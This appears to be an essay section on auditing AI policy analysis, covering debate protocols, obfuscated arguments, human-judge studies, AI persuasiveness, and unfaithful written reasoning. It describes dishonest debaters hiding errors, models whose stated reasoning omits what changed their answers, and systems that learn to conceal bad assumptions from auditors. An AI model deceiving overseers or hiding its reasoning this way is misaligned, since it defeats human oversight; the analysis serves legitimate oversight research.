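Most policy claims cannot go into Lean, so a person has to judge them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using one AI system to help people check another:

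1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, including objections to each other's statements.
4. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, which the developers use to train both.

The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. After training, developers could ask one system for an answer without holding a debate every time.

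A tax estimate shows how this could save work. Suppose an AI system claims that a bill would raise $6 billion, calculated by adding up the effects on the 207,696 records in the public IRS file. A rival system disputes the total. The first system then has to give a subtotal for each half of the records, and the rival picks the half that it says contains the error. The subtotals must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too. The two systems keep dividing the disputed half, and after at most 18 rounds they reach a single record. The judge only has to add two numbers in each round and work out one household's tax at the end. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

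Most arguments divide into more than two parts. If each claim depends on five others and the argument has six levels, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, end claims. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take one person about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A debate follows one path of six claims. If a single end claim is false, a random check of 40 has about a 0.3% chance of finding it, but a rival who knows where it is can lead the judge directly to it.

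Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy to complexity theory. If Alice makes a statement *x* about question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge's verdict is *H*, Alice can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

In other words, she can make a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob says. Longer debates add more alternating terms. If the number of turns can grow in proportion to the size of the question, or to some fixed power of it, perfect debaters can lead a fast judge to the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but in a debate the opponent finds the right question to ask.

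In an early test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating systems chose the pixels. This shows that debate can work in a very simple setting, but the test involved no human judges or written arguments.

Debate works only if the honest system can locate the flaw and the judge can settle the last claim. Both are demanding assumptions. If the honest system makes one wrong choice, the debate moves to a branch where every claim is true, and the dishonest system wins. An honest system that identifies the false branch correctly 90% of the time at each level will get through six levels only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

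The original theory also gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which the honest side needs a manageable amount even if its opponent uses far more, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For an estimate with 15,625 end claims, this requirement removes much of debate's appeal.

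### Errors that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they had found in tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to the problem.

The standard example uses prime numbers. The number 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, factors a computer can find instantly. If someone multiplies two random 300-digit primes, no publicly known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time, but a quick test can show that the result is not prime. A dishonest debater can call the number prime, divide the possible factors into five ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the five claims is false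 but cannot tell which.

The judge cannot simply accept the objection that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any sound argument.

A policy analysis could have this problem even if nobody intended to deceive. Suppose an AI system concludes that a tax cut would pay for itself, based on thousands of small estimates for different industries, regions and years. A rival system may point out that similar tax cuts lost a lot of money, which is good evidence against the total. But it may be unable to identify a wrong estimate, especially if the error is spread across many of them.

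### Prover-estimator debate

A newer procedure lets the honest side express doubt without locating the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs. The prover answers the question and the estimator says how likely the answer is to be right. They then proceed as follows:

1. The prover splits its argument into subclaims.
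2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the human judge can settle.

The prover gets a reward for correctly saying which way the estimator erred, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. It also gets a reward at the start if the estimator is inclined to agree with its answer.

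Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither system knows which. In an ordinary debate, the honest opponent would have to guess, with a 20% chance of being right. Here the estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each an 80% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all five to be true, its probability is zero. Now suppose the prover says 80% is too low for one subclaim, and the judge can immediately settle whether that subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.2 in four cases out of five and loses 0.8 in the fifth, so it gains nothing on average.

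The theorem makes strong assumptions about the argument. To win, an honest prover must be able to answer every question that could come up as the argument divides into subclaims. The argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims lead to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

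Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. Many budget claims are also stable. If a bill costs about $100 billion, small mistakes will not change the conclusion that it costs less than $150 billion. But if a bill saves $101 billion and costs $100 billion, the claim that it reduces the deficit is unstable, because a 2% error in either figure could reverse the conclusion. The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. That is a cautious choice for AI training, but it would be inconvenient for a legislature that needs to know whether such a bill reduces the deficit.

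An honest estimator can defeat false arguments even when they are unstable. It needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but the theorem's bound on the extra computing power contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With ρ equal to 4 and six levels, it is 1/4⁷, or about 0.00006, on a scale where a large error in the final round is worth nearly 1. Developers might have trouble training a system with such a small reward.

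A July 2026 revision of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how the earlier version defined stability. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and repaired the mistake. The corrected theorem improves the theory, but it cannot show that arguments about taxes or pollution are stable, or that people will judge the last claim correctly.

### What happened when people judged debates

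Most early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a long story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time after hearing from one person, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

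Other results were less encouraging. In two 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for competing answers to hard reading questions. The arguments did not make people more accurate, even when each side could reply to the other. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than a single adviser. It also clearly did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

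A judge who hasn't read a story can learn a lot from an accurate quotation, which often settles the question. A congressional aide who has the same data as an AI analyst but can't follow its reasoning is in a harder position.

The experiment most relevant to public policy used disputed claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks.

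Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds while the judge asked questions. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Each condition had 448 sessions, averaging about 11 minutes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the arguments.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
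|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Overall, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Among skeptical judges, the difference was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both skeptical judges and those with mainstream views, so the gap was smaller for skeptics mainly because the single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate.

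The most useful finding for governments is probably the danger of relying on a single adviser. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time. An official who asks one AI system for advice and gets a confident but wrong answer could easily be in the same position.

Judges still got three answers in ten wrong with debate. Their confidence was not very informative either. The study measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. Reporting 50% confidence every time would score 0.25.

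Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so the study does not show how debate affects people's judgments about climate. On COVID-19, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. A government might therefore prefer an AI judge, but citizens would then need a way to check that judge.

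All these studies tested whether debate works at a particular level of ability. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as the supervised system grows stronger relative to its supervisor. They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games and rated the systems with Elo scores, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about ten times for each loss. They estimated that supervision across that gap would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% in the other three, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. These figures already allow for chains in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one.

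The games were simple, and the exact percentages may not apply to budget analysis. But the results suggest that a procedure that worked with GPT-4o may not work with a stronger analyst, and that debate may hold up better than some other methods.

### Persuasive systems

A judge can also go wrong by believing whoever argues better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

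The systems' main advantage seems to have been providing more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual richness also mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener or using a larger model.

A judge cannot check 30 facts in a few minutes, and a long list may seem convincing even if the important fact is missing. The same problem would make a public hearing between an AI analyst and a human critic unfair, because the critic might be right about the one assumption that matters and still fail to persuade the audience. Limits on speed and length would help, since they removed the AI systems' advantage in the experiment.

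Persuading people is not the same as deceiving them, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, not whether their beliefs became less accurate. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides have the same ability to overwhelm the judge. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because the story being debated contained evidence that made it easier to argue well for the truth. It is unclear whether the same would happen with a disputed economic forecast.

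### When the last claim is itself an estimate

Return to the child tax credit. Landry and Nuñez estimated that full refundability would cost $17 billion a year, while JCT estimated $12 billion. An invented debate over the larger figure might go like this:

1. The rival system objects that $17 billion is too high.
2. It accepts the statute and the arithmetic but disputes the assumption that every eligible family would claim the credit.
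3. It argues that many parents with no earnings do not file tax returns.
4. The first system replies that many such families received payments when Congress expanded the credit in 2021.
5. The rival answers that those payments were largely automatic, and that under the new bill parents would have to file.

The judge now has to decide whether the share of families who claim would be closer to 100% or to 71%, the rate that would explain the whole gap. No document contains the answer. The judge hasn't verified either estimate, but the debate has still been useful because it has reduced a $5 billion disagreement to a question about filing tax returns, which a member of Congress can understand.

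Policy debates would work best when they end with something a judge can check, such as the wording of a law, the result of a cited study or the tax on one household. An honest AI system could also point out inconsistent assumptions, which generalist judges and citizen panels can already recognize once shown where to look.

Debate is much weaker when the last claim is about what would have happened without the policy. Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. The debaters can compare studies of similar policies, but the judge then has to decide which policy is most similar, and qualified economists often disagree about that.

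Some predictions can be checked later. The two systems could each predict how many families without earnings would claim the credit in its first year, and the IRS could then report the actual number. That number would come too late for the vote, but comparisons over many bills would show which system predicted more accurately and whether judges had tended to believe the right one.

Confidential data would limit debates as well. A rival system cannot find a mistake in the tax returns JCT uses without access to them, and the 18-step search would end with a real person's return. Congress could let both systems use the returns in a secure facility and appoint a judge with permission to see that final return. The public could read the rest of the debate but would have to trust the judge about the last step.

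Debaters can also share a mistake. In the COVID-19 experiment, one side was always right because each claim was either true or false, but two cost estimates can both be wrong. If both AI systems learned the same poor estimate of how parents respond to benefits, neither is likely to attack it, and the judge may never hear that anyone disputes it. Using systems from different developers would help somewhat, unless the developers trained them on the same studies.

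When the last claim is a disputed estimate, the judge should probably give a range instead of choosing a winner. If the evidence supports a take-up rate between 70% and 95%, the $17 billion estimate becomes roughly $12 billion to $16 billion. The judge could also name the assumption that accounts for the range and list the evidence for each end.

Before relying on debate, a legislature could run the same planted-error test that would suit citizen panels, with its staff judging AI debates about an open model such as Tax-Calculator. The most informative result would be whether the staff did better than chance when the two AI systems disagreed about how taxpayers would respond. Testing that would require a policy whose effect researchers had already measured well.

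## Whether superhuman policy analysis would be too complex to audit

Someone judging a debate between two AI systems can see what they disagree about, even if no evidence settles the question. If an AI system is much better than any human analyst, its analysis might be too complex for people to identify even the points in dispute. Suppose such a system advises a government to spend $500 million on training unemployed people instead of subsidizing their wages. If it can justify this only by listing thousands of small interactions among towns, employers and workers, the government has to decide whether to act on advice that nobody can explain.

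A pessimist could argue that it should not:

1. A government may legitimately base a policy on an analysis only if the public, or people acting for the public, can audit it.
2. Nobody can audit an analysis without following the reasons for its conclusion.
3. The best AI analyses will rest on reasons that no human can follow.
4. Therefore, a government may not legitimately base a policy on the best AI analyses.

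The conclusion follows if "follow the reasons" means the same thing in both places. Acting on it would require governments to use worse analyses even when they knew that better ones existed.

### Whether legitimacy requires an audit

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He worries more that people will be unable to understand these systems, even if nobody hides anything, than about secret data collection, which most critics focus on because it threatens privacy. His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software.

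He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. People need to know more than a system's purpose, though not every detail of how it works. If an algorithm selects people for tax audits, for example, taxpayers need to be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses.

If legislators cannot evaluate a policy estimate and always follow it, it is a weak defense to say that the estimate is only advice because legislators still decide and voters can remove them. But Danaher also thinks legitimacy depends partly on results, and he lists benefits of algorithms, such as catching more tax evaders. On his account, a large enough improvement in results might justify some loss of understanding.

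Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives a different reason for requiring an audit. He thinks it is a fallacy to infer that knowing best entitles someone to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, coercion needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A mistaken view can still qualify, though that of racists who want to rule other races does not. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, a government could not use it to justify coercing atheists. By the same reasoning, a citizen's doubt that an AI system is the best analyst counts even if the system is the best.

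But Estlund's model of a legitimate procedure is the jury trial, and American juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts. People should generally respect even a wrong verdict, because everyone can see that evidence, cross-examination and deliberation tend to produce correct ones. An AI analysis might meet Estlund's requirement in a similar way if the public could see that the system's testing procedure worked. The requirement therefore seems to support public tests of the system more than an explanation of each result.

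It is also unclear how far the requirement applies to advice. According to *Authority and Expertise*, Estlund discusses it mainly in relation to coercion and applies a weaker version to authority. The article instead opposes rule by experts on the ground that an expert's authority can make up for other people's unreliability only if obeying the expert does not raise very similar problems. A legislator who cannot judge a tax estimate may be just as bad at judging which AI system produces good ones.

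*Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that Estlund's argument does not refute some forms of rule by experts, but agrees that greater expertise does not always justify greater authority. One reason is that how a policy is chosen may affect whether it is feasible. People might pay a tax they had helped to choose but evade the same tax if a machine had chosen it.

Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, distinguishes three ways in which deference can be blind:

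- Informationally blind: the person deferring knows nothing about the issue.
- Reflectively blind: the person has no reason at all to defer to this adviser.
- Politically blind: the person has no reason to expect the adviser's decisions to match those she would make herself, given her own interests, values and aims, if she had the relevant information.

Lafont objects mainly to political blindness. She accepts informational blindness because citizens can govern themselves without understanding the science, as long as they set the priorities. During the pandemic, for example, doctors and economists could describe the options, but it was up to citizens to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

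*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* replies that deferring to technical experts is not blind, because their greater knowledge is a good reason to defer. But this rules out only reflective blindness, which is deferring without a good reason. Voters may still be deferring to an economist who knows far more than they do about unemployment but cares far less about it.

The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested that citizens could still govern themselves if they chose to follow whichever procedure was most likely to be correct. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, argues that freely consenting to blind deference does not make it democratic. People could also freely authorize a dictator whom they had the right to dismiss, and their country would still not be a democracy. She also thinks people cannot make a decision their own just because it is probably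 correct, since they would not know what else it commits them to.

A legislator who knows an AI system's conclusion but not the reason for it learns almost nothing that would help her with the next bill. Suppose the system is right that training is better than wage subsidies. If the reason is that employers replace existing workers with subsidized ones, she should also be suspicious of subsidies for apprentices. If the reason is that the subsidies end too soon, she should consider longer ones.

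These arguments support a more limited requirement than the pessimist's. The public should be able to set the goals, see the important trade-offs and check the grounds for trusting an analysis, but need not be able to follow every calculation. This requirement is easier to meet for an estimate of how many people would find work than for a recommendation, which also depends on whose jobs matter most and how much debt is acceptable. A government could ask the AI system only for estimates and leave the trade-offs to elected officials. The estimates would still involve some value choices, such as how heavily to discount future benefits, so the analysts would have to list those choices.

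### Whether an audit requires following the reasons

People often rely on experts whose reasons they cannot follow. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this can be rational, because a layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson could never understand or assess the expert's reasons. In his view, someone who refused to depend on any experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

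Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics experiment reported in a paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analyzed millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they were studying. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number. If an audit required one person to follow all the reasoning, nobody could have audited this paper.

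But Hardwig's argument does not easily extend to a system that no human understands. He says a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, every part had a physicist who understood it, and others in the same specialty could expose a colleague who was biased or incompetent. Laypeople cannot test an expert's arguments, so Hardwig thinks it matters more to them whether the expert has an interest in the answer, is hiding a mistake or is giving in to pressure from colleagues.

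If an AI system were better at policy analysis than every economist, economists would be in much the same position as laypeople. They would have to pay more attention to who built the system, what its developers rewarded it for, and whether anyone involved would profit from the policy.

A good record of predictions is the most promising substitute for understanding, since anyone can compare predictions with results. How much a record can establish depends on its length. If a system has made *n* correct predictions in a row and the cases are alike, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence:

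| Correct predictions in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A company that forecasts electricity demand every day can collect 300 results in less than a year. Congress passes only a handful of trillion-dollar laws in a decade, so collecting 300 results for them would take centuries. Even then, many of the results would be missing, because they depend on what would have happened without the law.

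The table's figures are also too optimistic for unusual policies, because they hold only if the next case is like the earlier ones. A system that has made 300 good predictions about cigarette and gasoline taxes might still be badly wrong about the first national basic income.

Testing the system on old policies would not solve this, because the results may have been in its training data. Asking a current model to predict the effects of the 1996 American welfare reform, for example, is partly a test of memory. New experiments are a fairer test. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. This is impressive for a model that is now old. But survey experiments measure how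 people answer questions, which is probably much easier to predict than how employers respond to a subsidy over ten years.

Governments could build a more relevant record by asking AI systems to predict the results of randomized pilot programs before they start. In the jobs example, officials could choose 40 towns, offer training in a random half of them and wage subsidies in the rest, and see which system's predictions were closest to the results. Nobody would need to understand how the systems reached their predictions. A pilot would still miss effects that appear only when the whole country adopts a program, such as changes in wages, and some decisions, such as leaving a currency union, cannot be piloted.

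When a policy is common and its results are measurable, an auditor can often check the analysis without following its reasoning. For a one-off policy, there is little to check besides the reasoning, so pessimists are close to right that superhuman analysis would be too complex to audit.

### Whether the best analyses would be beyond human understanding

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, such as the steps that justify the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex calculations.

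By this definition, governments already rely on opaque analysis, since nobody could work through all the records in a tax model by hand. But people can still audit much of such a model, because each record is easy to check and every step applies a rule about something familiar, such as income or deductions. The steps in a large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, are billions of multiplications, and an auditor could check any one of them without learning anything about jobs or taxes.

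More skilled auditors might not help. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people trying to understand them. Danaher also attributes opacity to interactions between programs and to trade secrets, and a legislature could at least change the rules on secrecy.

People can sometimes audit a very long argument without reading it, as the proof of the four-color theorem shows. The theorem holds that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that no two neighboring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which their computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. Humphreys mentions the proof as a case where mathematics raised new philosophical issues. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians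 were now accepting a theorem partly on experimental evidence, since nobody could survey the whole proof.

Other mathematicians later reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a general-purpose proof checker had fully verified. Hardly anyone doubts the four color theorem today, although no human has followed every step. But each arrangement in the proof either passes or fails an exact test, and no such test exists for whether employers will replace existing workers with subsidized ones.

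San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. For most citizens, the change from today's models to a superhuman AI system would probably be small, because they already cannot find out how JCT reached a particular estimate and could not find out how an AI system did either. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts but regards this as a compromise that they should improve on if they can. He also warns that data-mining technology may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

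The change would be much larger for the people who audit on the public's behalf. An economist at JCT can explain which assumption raised an estimate, and a congressional committee or a court can get another economist to dispute it. If no economist could understand the AI system's answer, the committee would have nobody to explain or dispute it.

Policy analysis may never become too complex to audit, even if AI systems become much better analysts than people. They could improve on human work by reading every relevant study, trying thousands of alternatives and making fewer arithmetic mistakes. Such an analysis would be very long, but people could check parts of it. The case for pessimism depends on a stronger claim, that the best predictions depend on so many weak, interacting causes that no short explanation is accurate. This may be true of some labor markets, but nobody has shown that it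 is true of policy in general.

An auditor also rarely needs all the reasons. People could usefully debate the 19 parameters that mattered most in Imperial College London's epidemic model, for example, without understanding the other 921.

The pessimist's argument therefore conflates following every step of an analysis with following the reasons that matter most. It is plausible that no human will follow every step of the best AI analyses, but an audit does not require that. Auditing a one-off policy does require following the most important reasons, but these are much less certain to be beyond human understanding.

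### Requiring a simpler analysis

If an AI system's reasons do turn out to be too complex, a government could refuse to use any analysis that its own staff cannot check. The jobs example shows what this might cost. Suppose a simple analysis, based on average results from earlier programs, and the AI system predict that the following numbers of people would find work:

| | Wage subsidies | Training |
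|---|---|---|
| Simple analysis | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| AI system | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Any economist can check the simple analysis, which favors subsidies. But if the AI system is right, a government that insists on analysis it can check will choose subsidies, and 2,000 fewer people will find work.

The government does not know which analysis is right. Suppose the AI system's figures are right with probability *q*, and the simple ones are right otherwise. Subsidies will then find work for an average of 3,000*q* + 6,000(1 − *q*) people, while training will find work for 5,000 in either case. Training is therefore the better choice if *q* is more than one third, so officials should take the AI system's advice even if they think it has only a 40% chance of being right.

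The answer changes if someone may have tampered with the AI system. Suppose a training company has influenced the system's figures, and only 1,000 people would find work through training if the system is wrong. Training is then the better choice only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. An audit is valuable partly because it can rule out tampering. Without one, the government might reasonably choose the simpler analysis even if it thought the AI system was probably right.

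The loss of accuracy may be small in practice. In a competition described by Salganik and colleagues (2020), 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and families' evictions. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected over many years, but the best predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of a simple model with four variables. Current AI systems are much stronger than the methods used then, but they cannot find information that is missing from the data.

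Developers can also train AI systems to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model on grade-school math problems, rewarding correct solutions that a weaker model rated as convincing. They also trained the strong model to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept, and the weaker model gradually learned to reject them. People with limited time became better at checking the solutions that were meant to be correct. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the strong model got more problems right, but its solutions became harder for people to check.

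The method needs an answer key, which exists for school math problems but not for most policy questions. Without one, developers could reward a system for analyses that seem easy to check, and the system might learn to leave out whatever was complicated.

Danaher doubts that a rule requiring understandable systems would be enough. He argues that companies and agencies that benefit from complex systems would resist it, and that it would be hard to introduce once those systems were widely used. Most citizens would also still need experts to explain the simpler systems. This last objection seems less serious for policy estimates than he suggests, because rival economists often have strong reasons to expose each other's mistakes.

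### Reading the system's written reasoning

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it. In the jobs example, the text might show that the system assumed subsidies would end after six months. Officials could then dispute that assumption without understanding the system's internal calculations.

An AI model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, examined cases where a hint slipped into a test question had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to audit. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reading the written reasoning had become a less reliable check for GPT-6 Astra.

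An auditor can test whether an estimate depends on a stated assumption by changing the assumption. In the invented tax example, changing the fall in sales from 5% to 10% should cut the predicted gain from $140 million to $80 million. If the system still predicts $140 million, the estimate was not based on the stated assumption. A drop to $80 million would not prove that it was, because the system might have selected the 5% to fit a figure it had already reached.

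Developers could also make the problem worse by training a system to write reasoning that auditors like. The system might learn to stop mentioning a bad assumption while still using it, so it is probably better not to reward or punish the text that auditors rely on.

### Letting other AI systems do the auditing

If humans cannot follow the analysis, other AI systems might. Danaher considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant that could explain the systems governments use. But he points out that companies and governments would still control the largest datasets, that most people would depend on someone else to design their assistant, and that they might do whatever it advised. He also notes that strong chess players could be poor partners for a computer because they overruled it too often. Citizens who overruled their assistant less often would get better answers but take less part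 in the decision.

A legislature could instead use several AI auditors, but they might all make the same mistakes. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, two auditors will both miss only 1%. But suppose half of each auditor's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because they were all trained on the same flawed studies. Even if their other misses are independent, two auditors will both miss about 5.3% of serious errors, and ten will all miss about 5%.

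There is good evidence that AI systems share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using AI auditors from several companies would therefore help less than it would if their errors were independent.

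A planted-error test, like the one for citizen panels, would reveal some of these blind spots. But people can plant only the errors they think of, so the test would be little help in measuring how well auditors catch mistakes too subtle for any human to invent. Auditors trained on different evidence, such as unpublished results from pilot programs, might catch more of those mistakes.

AI auditors will be easier to trust when they report a specific fault than when they report none. Suppose an auditor reports that the jobs system counted one town's factory twice. An official can look up the factory and confirm the mistake without understanding either system. If the auditor reports that the analysis is sound, the official has no single fact to look up that would confirm it. A legislature could pay auditors for each fault its staff confirm, but it should not treat a lack of reported faults as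 proof that the advice is good.
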